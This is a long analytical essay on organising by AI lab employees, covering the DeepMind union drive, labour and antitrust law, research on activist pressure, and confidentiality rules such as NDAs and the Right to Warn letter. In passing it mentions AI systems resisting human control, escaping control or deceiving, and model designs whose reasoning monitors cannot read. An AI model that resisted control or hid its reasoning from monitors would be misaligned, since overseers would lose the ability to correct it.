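Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google refused voluntary recognition on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that can order a binding ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported a CWU official's complaint that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", and Google's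 response that it had acted in good faith. The ballot had not yet been held on 1 December, when Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) put the number of staff it would cover at 1,200.

The employees she interviewed believe they are hard to replace. They said DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and its managers worry about people leaving. In May organisers had discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as the Gemini assistant, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*. No research strikes have taken place so far.

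A yes vote would not settle the ethical demands. DeepMind's management argues that the unions could negotiate only on matters such as hours and holiday, and British law largely supports this. When the committee orders recognition, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and anything else depends on what the two sides agree. Staff would therefore need to use their leverage over pay and hours, or the threat of a strike, to get a right to refuse military projects.

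Liguori's resignation in October got a quicker result on a different issue. She had organised inside DeepMind for a year before she left, and she published the contract clause that banned researchers for life from criticising the company. By early November Google had said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and Steinhorn writes that it is now looking at changing existing contracts too. But Liguori doesn't think leaving was the best tactic. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

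### Whether to quit or stay

People who want researchers to leave AI labs make two separate claims. The first is about the lab. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that advanced AI could bring war or a dangerous concentration of power as well as accidents and misuse, and that even supposedly good people might lock in their own values. If so, it is not very reassuring that a lab employs many careful people. The second claim is about the work. Coxon thought any job at Anthropic, even in safety, helped the company race.

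People who favour staying reply that the company will replace anyone who leaves, probably with someone less worried, and that the labs will keep building models either way. They also want someone inside the company who can object. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended taking a job at Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He says he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. That was courteous, but it also shows how soon an insider starts to consider what the company will think.

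Hirschman was sceptical of people who stay in order to object. He described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War became the Johnson administration's recognised dissenters. Their colleagues could predict what they would say and discounted it, and the dissenters felt better for having said it. A safety researcher who raises the same concern before every release could easily be co-opted in this way, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

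The case for resigning depends heavily on the person's job. It seems fairly strong for a pre-training researcher who believes the lab's more powerful models are dangerous, because his departure takes away some of the lab's ability to build them. If someone who tests models for deception leaves, the lab may build the same models with less testing. The argument that she should quit has to rest on the publicity, or on the idea that her presence makes the company look safer than it is.

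The two sides also need each other more than the dispute suggests. Coxon's account was more convincing because Hubinger and Marks, who had stayed, confirmed it, and they may have found it easier to speak because he had made the subject front-page news. But Hirschman's warning about the railways still applies. If the most worried people keep leaving, nobody will be left inside to confirm what the next person to leave says.

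### Scott Alexander's case for organising

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that employees who stay should organise. He thinks companies will have to negotiate if even a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, because so few people can do their jobs. Employees wouldn't need an officially recognised union, since American law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers. An organisation could demand information about how a company divides its computing power, protect members from unfair dismissal (OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October), and hold companies to promises such as the one on embedded evaluators. It might also help an honest company by making its promises more credible, since somebody inside could enforce them.

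His boldest idea is that staff at different companies could make deals with each other. Suppose OpenAI's managers tell researchers to adopt a looped transformer, a design that would make a model harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if told to build one. If both groups refused, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it.

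There is good evidence that an AI lab's staff can be too valuable to lose. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back in five days. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them all jobs and also wanted him back. Employees who want AI development to slow down would undermine their own cause by threatening to join a rival, so they have to be willing to stop work altogether. Most of the people companies have dismissed for activism, at Google and Amazon for example, were not researchers who were hard to replace. Alexander's argument probably holds for a few hundred people and gets weaker quickly after that.

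#### What counts as protected activity

He is right on the basic legal point. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists who were fired for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop on their own initiative.

But the Act doesn't cover supervisors or managers. Anyone who uses independent judgment to direct other people's work may fall outside it, and many of the researchers with the most leverage lead teams. Protection also depends on the subject of the protest. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Court allowed employees to campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but warned that the link to their interests as employees could become too weak for the Act to protect them. In a 1981 case about what employers must bargain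 over, the Court gave product design as an example of a decision that affects employment only indirectly. Alexander concedes that the risk of human extinction probably wouldn't count as a working condition. He suggests starting with the automation of researchers' own jobs, which seems sensible because job losses are an ordinary labour issue.

The looped transformer example is weaker than he allows. Researchers who refuse one task while being paid for the rest are on a partial strike, which the law generally does not protect. To be protected, they would have to stop work completely, and the company could then hire permanent replacements, though it would have to offer the strikers suitable jobs as they opened up. Public criticism is also risky. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning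 their pay dispute. A current employee who wrote what Coxon wrote, with no reference to working conditions, might be no better protected.

Alexander answers that none of this matters much, because a company would look terrible if it fired dozens of leading researchers. He may be right, but then his argument depends on scarcity and publicity, and very little on the law. He also remarks that court cases may take longer than human-level AI takes to arrive. He means this to reassure organisers who break the rules, but the same delay would hurt an organiser who is fired illegally and has to wait, as Cunningham and Costa did.

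#### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and The Irish Times reports that this worries AI executives. Unions have more freedom because, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), a union is generally exempt as long as it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with groups outside the labour movement. But in *Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945), a union of electrical workers lost the exemption because it had joined with employers to keep competitors out of the New York market.

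If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their own to refuse the same work, for reasons connected with their jobs, they might be legally safe. If Altman and Amodei encouraged them, to get a slowdown the two companies could not lawfully agree on, the arrangement would look much like *Allen Bradley*. Alexander admits that his example may be on the border of legality. But he particularly recommends these deals to staff who already trust their executives, and a court would be most likely to suspect the executives' involvement in those cases.

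### If AI takes over the research

The third view depends on companies needing their researchers, and the companies are trying to reduce that need. Alexander thinks AI could begin to make lab researchers obsolete as soon as next year, and he urges them to act while they still have leverage. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn much the same. In June Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the new code in its codebase. A strike would disrupt a lab less if its AI systems could keep experiments running, although Liguori argues that people must constantly maintain those systems.

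Anything that staff win now therefore has to last after the company stops worrying about losing them. Google's AI principles had no legal force, so the company could withdraw the part that mattered most. An individual right to refuse military work, written into DeepMind's employment contracts, would be much harder to withdraw, but it wouldn't achieve much if an AI system could do the work an employee refused. Independent ethics oversight, which the DeepMind staff are also demanding, could keep working even if the company needed very few researchers. It would be a responsibility structure, and whether it worked would depend on who appointed its members and what they could stop.

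## Whether outside pressure and inside structures strengthen each other

Staff at DeepMind want an independent body to check the company's military work, while campaigners outside want Google to give that work up. People who think such efforts help each other often say that outside pressure and inside structures "amplify" each other. That is true only if the two achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. A campaign and an ethics committee can both work without either making the other more effective.

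### Amplification as a formula

Suppose campaigners want 400 companies to publish their safety tests. The companies are in four groups of 100. One group faces a campaign, one has a responsibility structure such as an ethics committee, one has both and one has neither. This table uses invented numbers to show how many companies in each group are publishing their tests two years later.

| | No campaign | Campaign |
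|---|---|---|
| No structure | 5 | 15 |
| Structure | 10 | 40 |

Five companies in 100 publish without any prompting. A campaign alone adds 10 to that and a structure alone adds 5, so if the effects simply added up, 20 companies with both would publish. The table has 40. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = both − campaign only − structure only + neither = 40 − 15 − 10 + 5 = 20

A positive number means that outside pressure and inside structures strengthen each other, and zero means that neither changes the other's effect. A negative number means that the structure weakens the effect of the pressure, as critics of ethics teams expect when a press office tells reporters that a team is working on the problem.

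Whether the two strengthen each other can depend on whether their separate effects are expected to add or multiply. In the example, 5 companies publish with neither, a campaign triples that number, and a structure doubles it. With both, 20 companies would publish if the effects added (5 + 10 + 5), and 30 if they multiplied (5 × 3 × 2). The 40 in the table is above both predictions, but 25 would be above the first and below the second.

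A more serious problem is that the same table could appear even if campaigns and structures had no effect. Suppose some companies are receptive and publish their tests half the time whatever anyone does, while the rest never publish. Receptive companies tend to set up committees, and campaigners tend to approach companies that might agree. The groups could then look like this.

| Group | Receptive companies | Companies that publish |
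|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 5 |
| Structure only | 20 | 10 |
| Campaign only | 30 | 15 |
| Both | 80 | 40 |

The last column has the same figures as before, and the interaction is still 20. But the companies with both a campaign and a committee did well only because most of them were receptive to begin with. Companies whose employee networks pressed for partner benefits may also have been more receptive to begin with.

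### Campaigns against 300 American companies

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. They counted two kinds of challenge, boycotts reported in the news and shareholder proposals on social issues. Anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's stock for a year could submit such a proposal for a vote at its annual meeting. They also noted when each company first published a social responsibility report or gave a board committee responsibility for the subject.

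Their theory is that companies adopt such reports and committees to defend themselves but become easier to influence as a result. A report gives critics facts to quote, and a committee makes particular directors answerable for what goes wrong. Their example is Nike, which resisted complaints about sweatshop labour for years before adopting a code of conduct for its factories in 1999. In 2001 it began publishing a report and set up a board committee with four independent directors. They add that Nike had agreed to all but two of its shareholders' social proposals in the previous twenty years. That is slightly awkward for the theory, because several of those years came before the committee existed.

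The results fit the first half of the theory fairly well. Each additional challenge in a year raised the odds that a company would set up a committee the next year by about 26 percent, and the odds of a first report by about 16 percent. The estimate for reports is less certain, at less than two standard errors from zero.

To test the second half, McDonnell and her co-authors measured how receptive each company was by its responses to shareholder proposals. A receptive company agreed to the request, and the shareholders withdrew the proposal. A neutral company let the proposal go to a vote. A resistant one asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot. From these responses they gave each company a score between −1 and 1.

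They then paired 121 adoptions of a report or committee with companies that had looked equally likely to adopt one that year but hadn't. A year after the adoption, the gap between the two groups had moved by 0.23 in the adopters' favour. Most of that change came from a fall of about 0.15 in the matched companies' scores, while the adopters' scores rose by less than 0.1. So the structures may mainly have stopped companies from becoming more hostile. After four years, a gap of 0.21 remained in the 73 pairs that the researchers could still follow.

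This is good evidence that structures matter, but it covers only part of the formula. The score describes how a company behaves when challenged, so the study compares companies under pressure with and without a structure, which are the 40 and the 15 in the invented table. It has no equivalent of the 10 and the 5, so it can't show whether pressure and structure together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. McDonnell and colleagues describe a chain in which pressure produces structures and structures make the next campaign easier. A movement might care more about that chain than about the interaction, particularly if it expects to make another demand.

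They also used scores from a firm that rates social performance to check whether the adopters had simply become more responsible companies. The adopters' scores had not improved relative to the others'. This supports the claim that the committees and reports themselves led companies to agree to more requests, but a campaigner who wants cleaner factories could read it as bad news, because the companies' overall conduct had not visibly improved.

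#### Which companies campaigners choose

The same data give some support to the worry that receptive companies attract campaigns. Companies received an average of 0.63 social proposals in years when they counted as receptive, compared with 0.30 when neutral and 1.46 when resistant. Resistant companies also faced the most boycotts. In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists prefer the two extremes, presumably because a receptive company offers a likely win and a hostile one is a useful opponent.

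This makes the bias hard to predict. Campaigns will look more effective than they are if campaigners mostly target receptive companies, and less effective if they mostly target hostile ones. The neutral group also includes companies that hardly anyone had challenged, which may be neutral only because they had faced so few demands.

Timing also matters. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026) studied 2,500 campaigns against US companies in *NGO Activism*. Campaigns that coincided with the annual meeting drew a lot of attention but had little immediate influence. Those that began before the meeting made shareholder proposals significantly more likely to succeed and improved companies' environmental and social performance. Pressure and a formal channel seem to have worked together in these cases, since the campaigns had time to affect the vote. However, the groups chose their own dates. Fioretti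 and his co-authors think that campaign groups seek visibility when they are young and influence once they have credibility, so the success of campaigns that began before the meeting may be partly due to the groups' experience.

Neither McDonnell's data nor Fioretti's include employees who shared the campaigners' aims. King, who worked on the 2015 study, told Kellogg Insight that companies need new expertise to write a responsibility report and that "in many cases they're bringing in former activists". If so, these insiders may be why the reports work, but King was speaking in an interview, and nobody has counted the former activists companies have brought in.

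### Which diversity measures changed who became a manager

Research on diversity programmes gives much more detail about what structures do once they exist. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 private US workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They took each workplace's make-up from the annual reports that employers must send to the federal government, and asked personnel managers when the workplace had started and stopped seven kinds of diversity measure.

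The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time. This removes the effect of lasting differences between receptive and hostile employers, because a consistently receptive employer was just as receptive before it set up a committee. It doesn't remove the effect of changes within a workplace, such as a new boss who sets up a committee and also promotes more women. As a partial check, they repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted each measure at some point, and got similar results.

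The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after an employer adopted each measure. A dash means the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
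| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

The first three measures make somebody responsible for the result. An affirmative action plan, for example, sets yearly targets for hiring and promotion and normally comes with an officer who answers for them. These three were the only measures that helped more than one group without harming another. Kalev and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an executive who wants a specialised goal pursued should appoint a specialist. When diversity is everybody's job, managers with production quotas neglect it. Training doesn't change those quotas and may cause resentment.

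Snibbe (2007) reports Kalev's example of a law firm with few women. A committee would probably notice that senior lawyers kept giving the best cases to men, tell the partners, and help them set a target for sharing out the cases. It would also notice that the training wasn't helping.

The gains were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. The data also group all managers above first-line supervisors together, so they can't show whether anyone reached the top. *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later study by the same researchers, Kalev and Dobbin, covered more than 800 firms and again found that diversity taskforces worked well, while policies that existed mostly on paper often backfired.

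#### Two real tests of interaction

Unlike McDonnell and her co-authors, Kalev's team tested interactions. Mentoring raised black women's odds by about 35 percent in workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity and had no clear effect on them elsewhere. Training helped white women only where there was such a structure. Of the twelve combinations of programme and disadvantaged group, four did significantly better with a structure and none did significantly worse. Without a responsible person, pairs of programmes did no better than the same programmes did separately. This is decent evidence that responsibility structures make a company's other programmes more effective.

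These programmes all came from inside, however. The nearest thing in the study to outside pressure is a federal contract, because the government can inspect contractors and requires them to write affirmative action plans. The results are mixed. Committees did about as well at contractors as at other workplaces. Affirmative action plans did more for black men at contractors, but full-time diversity staff did less, raising black men's odds by about 10 percent at contractors and 27 percent elsewhere. The difference was similar for black women.

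Perhaps contractors already had an officer who dealt with the government, so a further appointment changed less. In that case pressure and structure were partly substitutes, and the interaction was negative. A federal inspector is also very different from a boycott, since the inspector has legal powers and a standard form to fill in. Discrimination lawsuits, which are closer to private politics because individuals bring them, raised white women's odds by about 15 percent. But contracts were the only outside pressure tested for interaction, so we don't know whether lawsuits achieved more at workplaces that had a committee.

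Kalev and her co-authors asked personnel managers for the dates of each measure, but not whether an employee had campaigned for it. Their category of networking programmes includes both lunch groups that swap career advice and networks that press for new policies. The harm to black men may come from white colleagues' hostility towards black employees who organise, which earlier interview studies had described. An employee group can win a policy and still damage its members' careers.

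### The movement against biotechnology in Germany

In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) examined whether six German drug companies had sympathisers inside them in the 1980s, when environmentalists, feminists and church groups were campaigning against genetic engineering. They interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists, and collected 295 newspaper articles along with company documents and television footage.

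The campaigners against biotechnology in Germany found no insider activists in the companies. Neither scientists nor executives took up the campaigners' cause, and labour leaders thought the campaigners were a threat to jobs. Public relations departments, which deal most with outside critics, organised the counter-attack. The movement didn't get the law it wanted either, but some of the companies largely gave up producing biotechnology in Germany.

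The pressure worked by weakening the people who wanted biotechnology. An executive who promoted it now brought protests and bad publicity on colleagues whose support he needed for other projects. Some scientists whom one company had sent to its American laboratory did not want to work on biotechnology when they came home, and others didn't tell their children what they did because teachers would criticise them. Executives in the chemicals divisions, competing for the same money, could cite public opposition as a reason to spend it on chemicals.

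The campaign also affected companies' investment calculations. Activists filed objections to building permits and took companies to court. Approval took a few months for Boehringer Mannheim's expansion in Bavaria but at least four years for Hoechst's plant in Frankfurt. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30 percent, so executives could find the investment less attractive without agreeing with the protesters.

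The companies responded differently. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim made little except medicines, and they carried on because their executives thought they had no future without biotechnology. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF also made chemicals, so they had something else to invest in, and their boards had fewer people with a stake in drugs. But activists also targeted these three most, partly because of their size and their record on pollution, and six companies are too few to separate the two explanations. The movement did not always stop the work. Bayer moved production to Berkeley, California, and BASF put its main research centre near Boston.

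Opponents of advanced AI might find this more encouraging than the research on insider activists, because the campaign needed neither an inside ally nor an ethics committee. By analogy, pressure should affect Google and Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic, because executives at Google and Meta can put the money into other businesses. The analogy also suggests that some of the work would move to places with fewer protesters.

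### Whether campaigners help or discredit the insider

Outside campaigns may help or hurt insiders who share their aims. In a 2020 work on protest and government, the sociologist Ann Mische argues that reformers inside institutions often need disruptive outsiders to overcome inertia, and that outsiders need someone inside to turn a demand into a working programme. She cites research by Kenneth Andrews on Mississippi after the civil rights movement, which found that counties where activist groups kept up both pressure and talks with officials were more successful in getting money for local anti-poverty programmes. She also describes how reforms elsewhere shrank after protests died down and the activists took jobs running the programmes. This suggests that if pressure and structure do help each other, the pressure has to continue after the structure exists.

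Protests outside a company may make a manager think worse of a colleague who agrees with the protesters. This is the negative form of the radical flank effect. Researchers have tested both the positive and negative forms, mostly on members of the public.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. The researchers kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the demands and tactics of another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants thought the moderate group was less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

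Two experiments in *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, had more mixed results. In the first, 485 people in the United Kingdom read an invented news story about protests against a university that was cutting its sustainable catering, and the presence of a radical group increased support for the moderates. In the second, 455 Americans read about protests against fracking, and the radical group mainly reduced support for itself. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

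An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six further experiments, by Willer, Matthew Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the movement. Both sets of results can be true because one concerns the movement as a whole and the other a moderate group that people can tell apart from the radicals. An insider should therefore hope that her managers see her as an alternative to the protesters, not as one of them.

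Schifeling and Hoffman (2019), in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, used software to analyse about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015, when the activist Bill McKibben and his group 350.org took up the fossil fuel divestment campaign. Divestment itself made limited headway in the debate, but previously fringe ideas, such as a carbon tax, got more attention and began to look more respectable.

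The news study's result seems to conflict with Simpson's finding that only tactics matter, because McKibben's demand was radical while most of his campaign's tactics were fairly ordinary. But the studies measured different things, and a reader can come to see a carbon tax as a normal topic without feeling any closer to the people who propose it. The news study also had no comparison country where McKibben hadn't campaigned, and other events in those years, including preparations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement, could have made a carbon tax more newsworthy.

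None of these experiments involved managers. A participant in an online study reads a paragraph about strangers, but a manager knows the insider, decides her pay and may have had to answer complaints that the campaign provoked. He has more information than the participants and more reason to be angry. The campus sustainability managers who secretly helped students with divestment evidently didn't expect the contrast to work in their favour.

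### Criticism of AI labs and the people who work there

In December 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, argued that outside criticism of AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He said this was because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

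Wiblin's argument implies that the effect of outside criticism depends on a company's workforce rather than on an internal committee. Criticism should achieve a lot at a company whose staff care about it and are hard to replace, and much less where either condition fails. This fits the view that insiders' power comes from their ability to leave, though on Wiblin's account they may not have to leave, or even complain, if managers can guess what they are thinking.

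His main example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the federal government could stop a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI safety. After the text leaked, Anthropic drew heavy criticism online. Its head of federal affairs published a long defence, Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws.

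By Wiblin's account, this was a partial concession. The company seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators and require kill switches, but it was not offering them the power to stop training. He asked Anthropic's employees to tell the company that the proposal was bad, and thought it would probably improve if they kept up the pressure.

The episode shows that outside criticism can move an AI company quickly. It is weaker evidence for his explanation that fear of losing staff made the difference, because Anthropic had other reasons to give way. It needs legislators' trust, and it sells itself to customers as the careful company. To test his explanation, we would need to know what managers said to each other that week, or at least whether employees had threatened to leave. Wiblin also wants more people to do this work, which may influence his verdict on the general record, and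 campaigns that companies ignored are much easier to forget.

In this example, information passed from outsiders to insiders, the reverse of the usual brokerage. Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted the bill privately, so insiders were hardly more able to object to it than outsiders. Many employees therefore learned from the leak and the criticism that followed what their employer was doing. Providing such information may be one of the more useful things campaigners can do for sympathetic staff, who often know a lot about their own team but little about the policy department. 80,000 Hours is also unusually well placed to affect recruitment, since it advises people on which jobs to take.

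Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems resist human control, has collected testimonials from lab employees. These give campaigners evidence that a company can't easily dismiss as uninformed, as Coxon's account did after he resigned. Giving a testimonial is riskier for employees than relying on Wiblin's mechanism, which works even if they say nothing.

#### When campaigners make the insider's job harder

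The research contains few clear cases of campaigners harming insiders, and it rarely follows employees who gave up. One possible case is from November 2025, when OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after learning of a threat from a man who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI. The company advised them to take off their badges when they left the building. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence. There is no public account of how the incident affected safety researchers, but it can't have made it easier to suggest inviting critics in to talk. If Simpson's results apply here, the public might think better of more moderate groups after such an incident, but employees who had just been advised to take off their badges might not distinguish between the groups.

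Leaks are a second and probably more common way for outsiders to cause trouble. According to Wiblin, Wall Street Journal reporting suggests that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October began with a leak investigation. Campaigners and journalists need inside information, and whenever they publish it, the company has a reason to look for the source. Colleagues who leaked nothing then have to be more careful about whom they meet.

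Campaigners can also make an insider's proposal harder for managers to accept. If a researcher proposes slower releases as ordinary engineering caution, her managers might consider the idea on its merits. Once protesters demand the same thing, agreeing to it looks like giving in. But the AI ethics staff who asked colleagues to imagine a ProPublica investigation found outside pressure useful. This may be because no investigation had happened yet, so managers could still act without appearing to give in.

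### What data would settle the matter

To settle the question, a study would need to record, for each company and each demand, whether outsiders campaigned, whether a responsibility structure existed and what it could decide, whether an employee was already pressing for the same thing, and what the company did. It would also need to include demands that failed. McDonnell and her co-authors had data on outside campaigns and what companies did, and a rough measure of responsibility structures. The German study had data on employees pressing from inside, but for only six companies.

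Choosing targets at random would be the best way to deal with the problem of receptive companies. A campaign group able to approach 100 companies could list 200, half with a committee and half without, and draw 50 from each half by lot. Campaigners would dislike giving up their choice of targets, so they could instead keep the targets they chose and draw lots only for the order in which they approached them. Researchers could then compare the companies already approached with those still waiting.

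Researchers would need many companies to measure this interaction. With 100 in each group, as in the invented table, the 20-point interaction would have a margin of error of about 14 points. If the true interaction were only 10 points, they would need roughly 370 companies in each group, or nearly 1,500 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Most published studies of insider activists cover a handful of organisations, so researchers could easily miss an effect of this size or find one that wasn't there.

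This approach won't work for frontier AI labs because there are fewer than ten of them. Researchers would have to compare demands instead of companies. They could list what outsiders have asked of the labs over several years, such as admitting embedded evaluators or ending gag clauses. For each demand, they could then find out when staff first raised it internally and whether any committee had the power to act on it. The internal dates would be hard to get because companies treat them as confidential. An employee organisation could keep its own log of these dates, and an embedded evaluator might be able to check it.

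Wiblin's mechanism would be easier to test. Labs know how many candidates turn down their offers and how many employees resign each month. If criticism works because companies fear losing people, refusals and resignations should rise after a scandal, or managers should at least expect them to, and the companies with the most to lose should give way soonest. Recruiters and former managers could describe much of this without revealing anything about the models. Nobody has published such figures for any of the 2026 episodes.

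An experiment with real managers could test how outside pressure affects the insider's standing. Each manager would read the same proposal from the same employee, and some would first read about a campaign that made a similar demand, either politely or by blocking the entrance. If managers rated the proposal higher after reading about the blockade, Simpson's contrast effect would hold inside companies too. The experiment should also vary whether the employee had ever met the campaigners, because employees who act as brokers usually have.

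## Whether lab researchers can work with outsiders and keep their jobs

An HP employee in the 1990s could tell gay rights campaigners nearly everything she knew about the company's benefits. HP explained those benefits to its recruits, and learning that gay partners had no medical cover would not have helped a competitor improve its products. A broker needs contact with both sides, and she could have it on this subject without giving away anything valuable.

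Safety researchers at AI labs often can't work with outsiders and keep their jobs. If a researcher worries that her company's next model will do most of its reasoning in a form people can't read, explaining that worry to outsiders would also reveal how the company improved the model, which rivals would like to know. American law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab that ignored leaks could lose some of that protection, so it has a reason to investigate even small ones.

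Labs have other reasons to be strict. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which summarises an NDTV investigation, reports that OpenAI staff complained to managers about weak security before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a room where executives met. Many safety researchers want labs to guard their secrets better, because a stolen model could be dangerous.

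An investigation can also reach a researcher's private messages. California law generally forbids employers to demand them but makes an exception for messages relevant to a misconduct investigation. The partner-benefits activists in Minneapolis–St. Paul gave their employers little reason to look through anyone's private messages.

### Evaluators, independent researchers and campaigners

What a lab employee can lawfully tell an outsider depends mostly on who the outsider is.

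Lab researchers can share the most with an outside evaluator under contract. METR, a non-profit that assesses what AI models can do and how they might escape human control, works inside labs on agreed terms, and staff can give it confidential information within those terms without leaking. The terms can leave out the subject that matters most, however. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR but not to discuss "model architectures", the internal designs of its models. An evaluator also has to keep what it learns confidential, so it can publish only what the lab has agreed to release.

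Independent researchers work on the same problems without a contract with a lab. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be deceptive, employs several. A lab employee can discuss published work with them, give general technical opinions, and share whatever her company has cleared. But her opinions can hint at confidential information. If she has seen the next model and says that models' reasoning may soon become unreadable, her listener learns more than he would from an academic making the same forecast.

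California's Labor Code forbids employers to control their employees' political activity. In a case that gay rights groups brought against a telephone company, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that political activity includes campaigning for gay rights. A researcher can therefore probably join a group that opposes her employer's work, but the group can lawfully receive from her only opinions and information that is already public or that the company has cleared. A campaigner who publishes a trade secret that she knows an employee leaked also risks a lawsuit.

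The same person can move between these roles. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood in the summer of 2026 when METR contracted him to help with an investigation at OpenAI, and METR later hired him. While he was METR's contractor, an OpenAI employee could properly tell him things about the company's records that might have been a leak a month earlier. OpenAI staff had to keep track of which role he was in when they wrote to him, and anyone who later read the messages would have to do the same.

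### Non-disparagement agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, the main risk for an OpenAI researcher who wanted to speak out was financial. The company asked people who left to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of his shares at nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

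On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be causing the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because it covers illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

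They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Do not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics by withholding their earned shares.
2. Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

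The principles are more cautious than the title suggests, because the signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel before going public if the company had a proper one.

Companies moved furthest on allowing criticism. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous, but by 2026 some OpenAI staff were criticizing the company under their own names. Mowshowitz quotes a post by Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, who wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. But Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism lasted until Liguori published it in autumn 2026.

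Staff gained much less freedom to share technical information, even when they thought it harmless. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also raised security concerns with the board and, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, had refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

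Both cases are hard to judge because each employee had annoyed managers by raising concerns, but the company also had another reason for the dismissal that outsiders couldn't check.

### How three OpenAI researchers worked with outsiders

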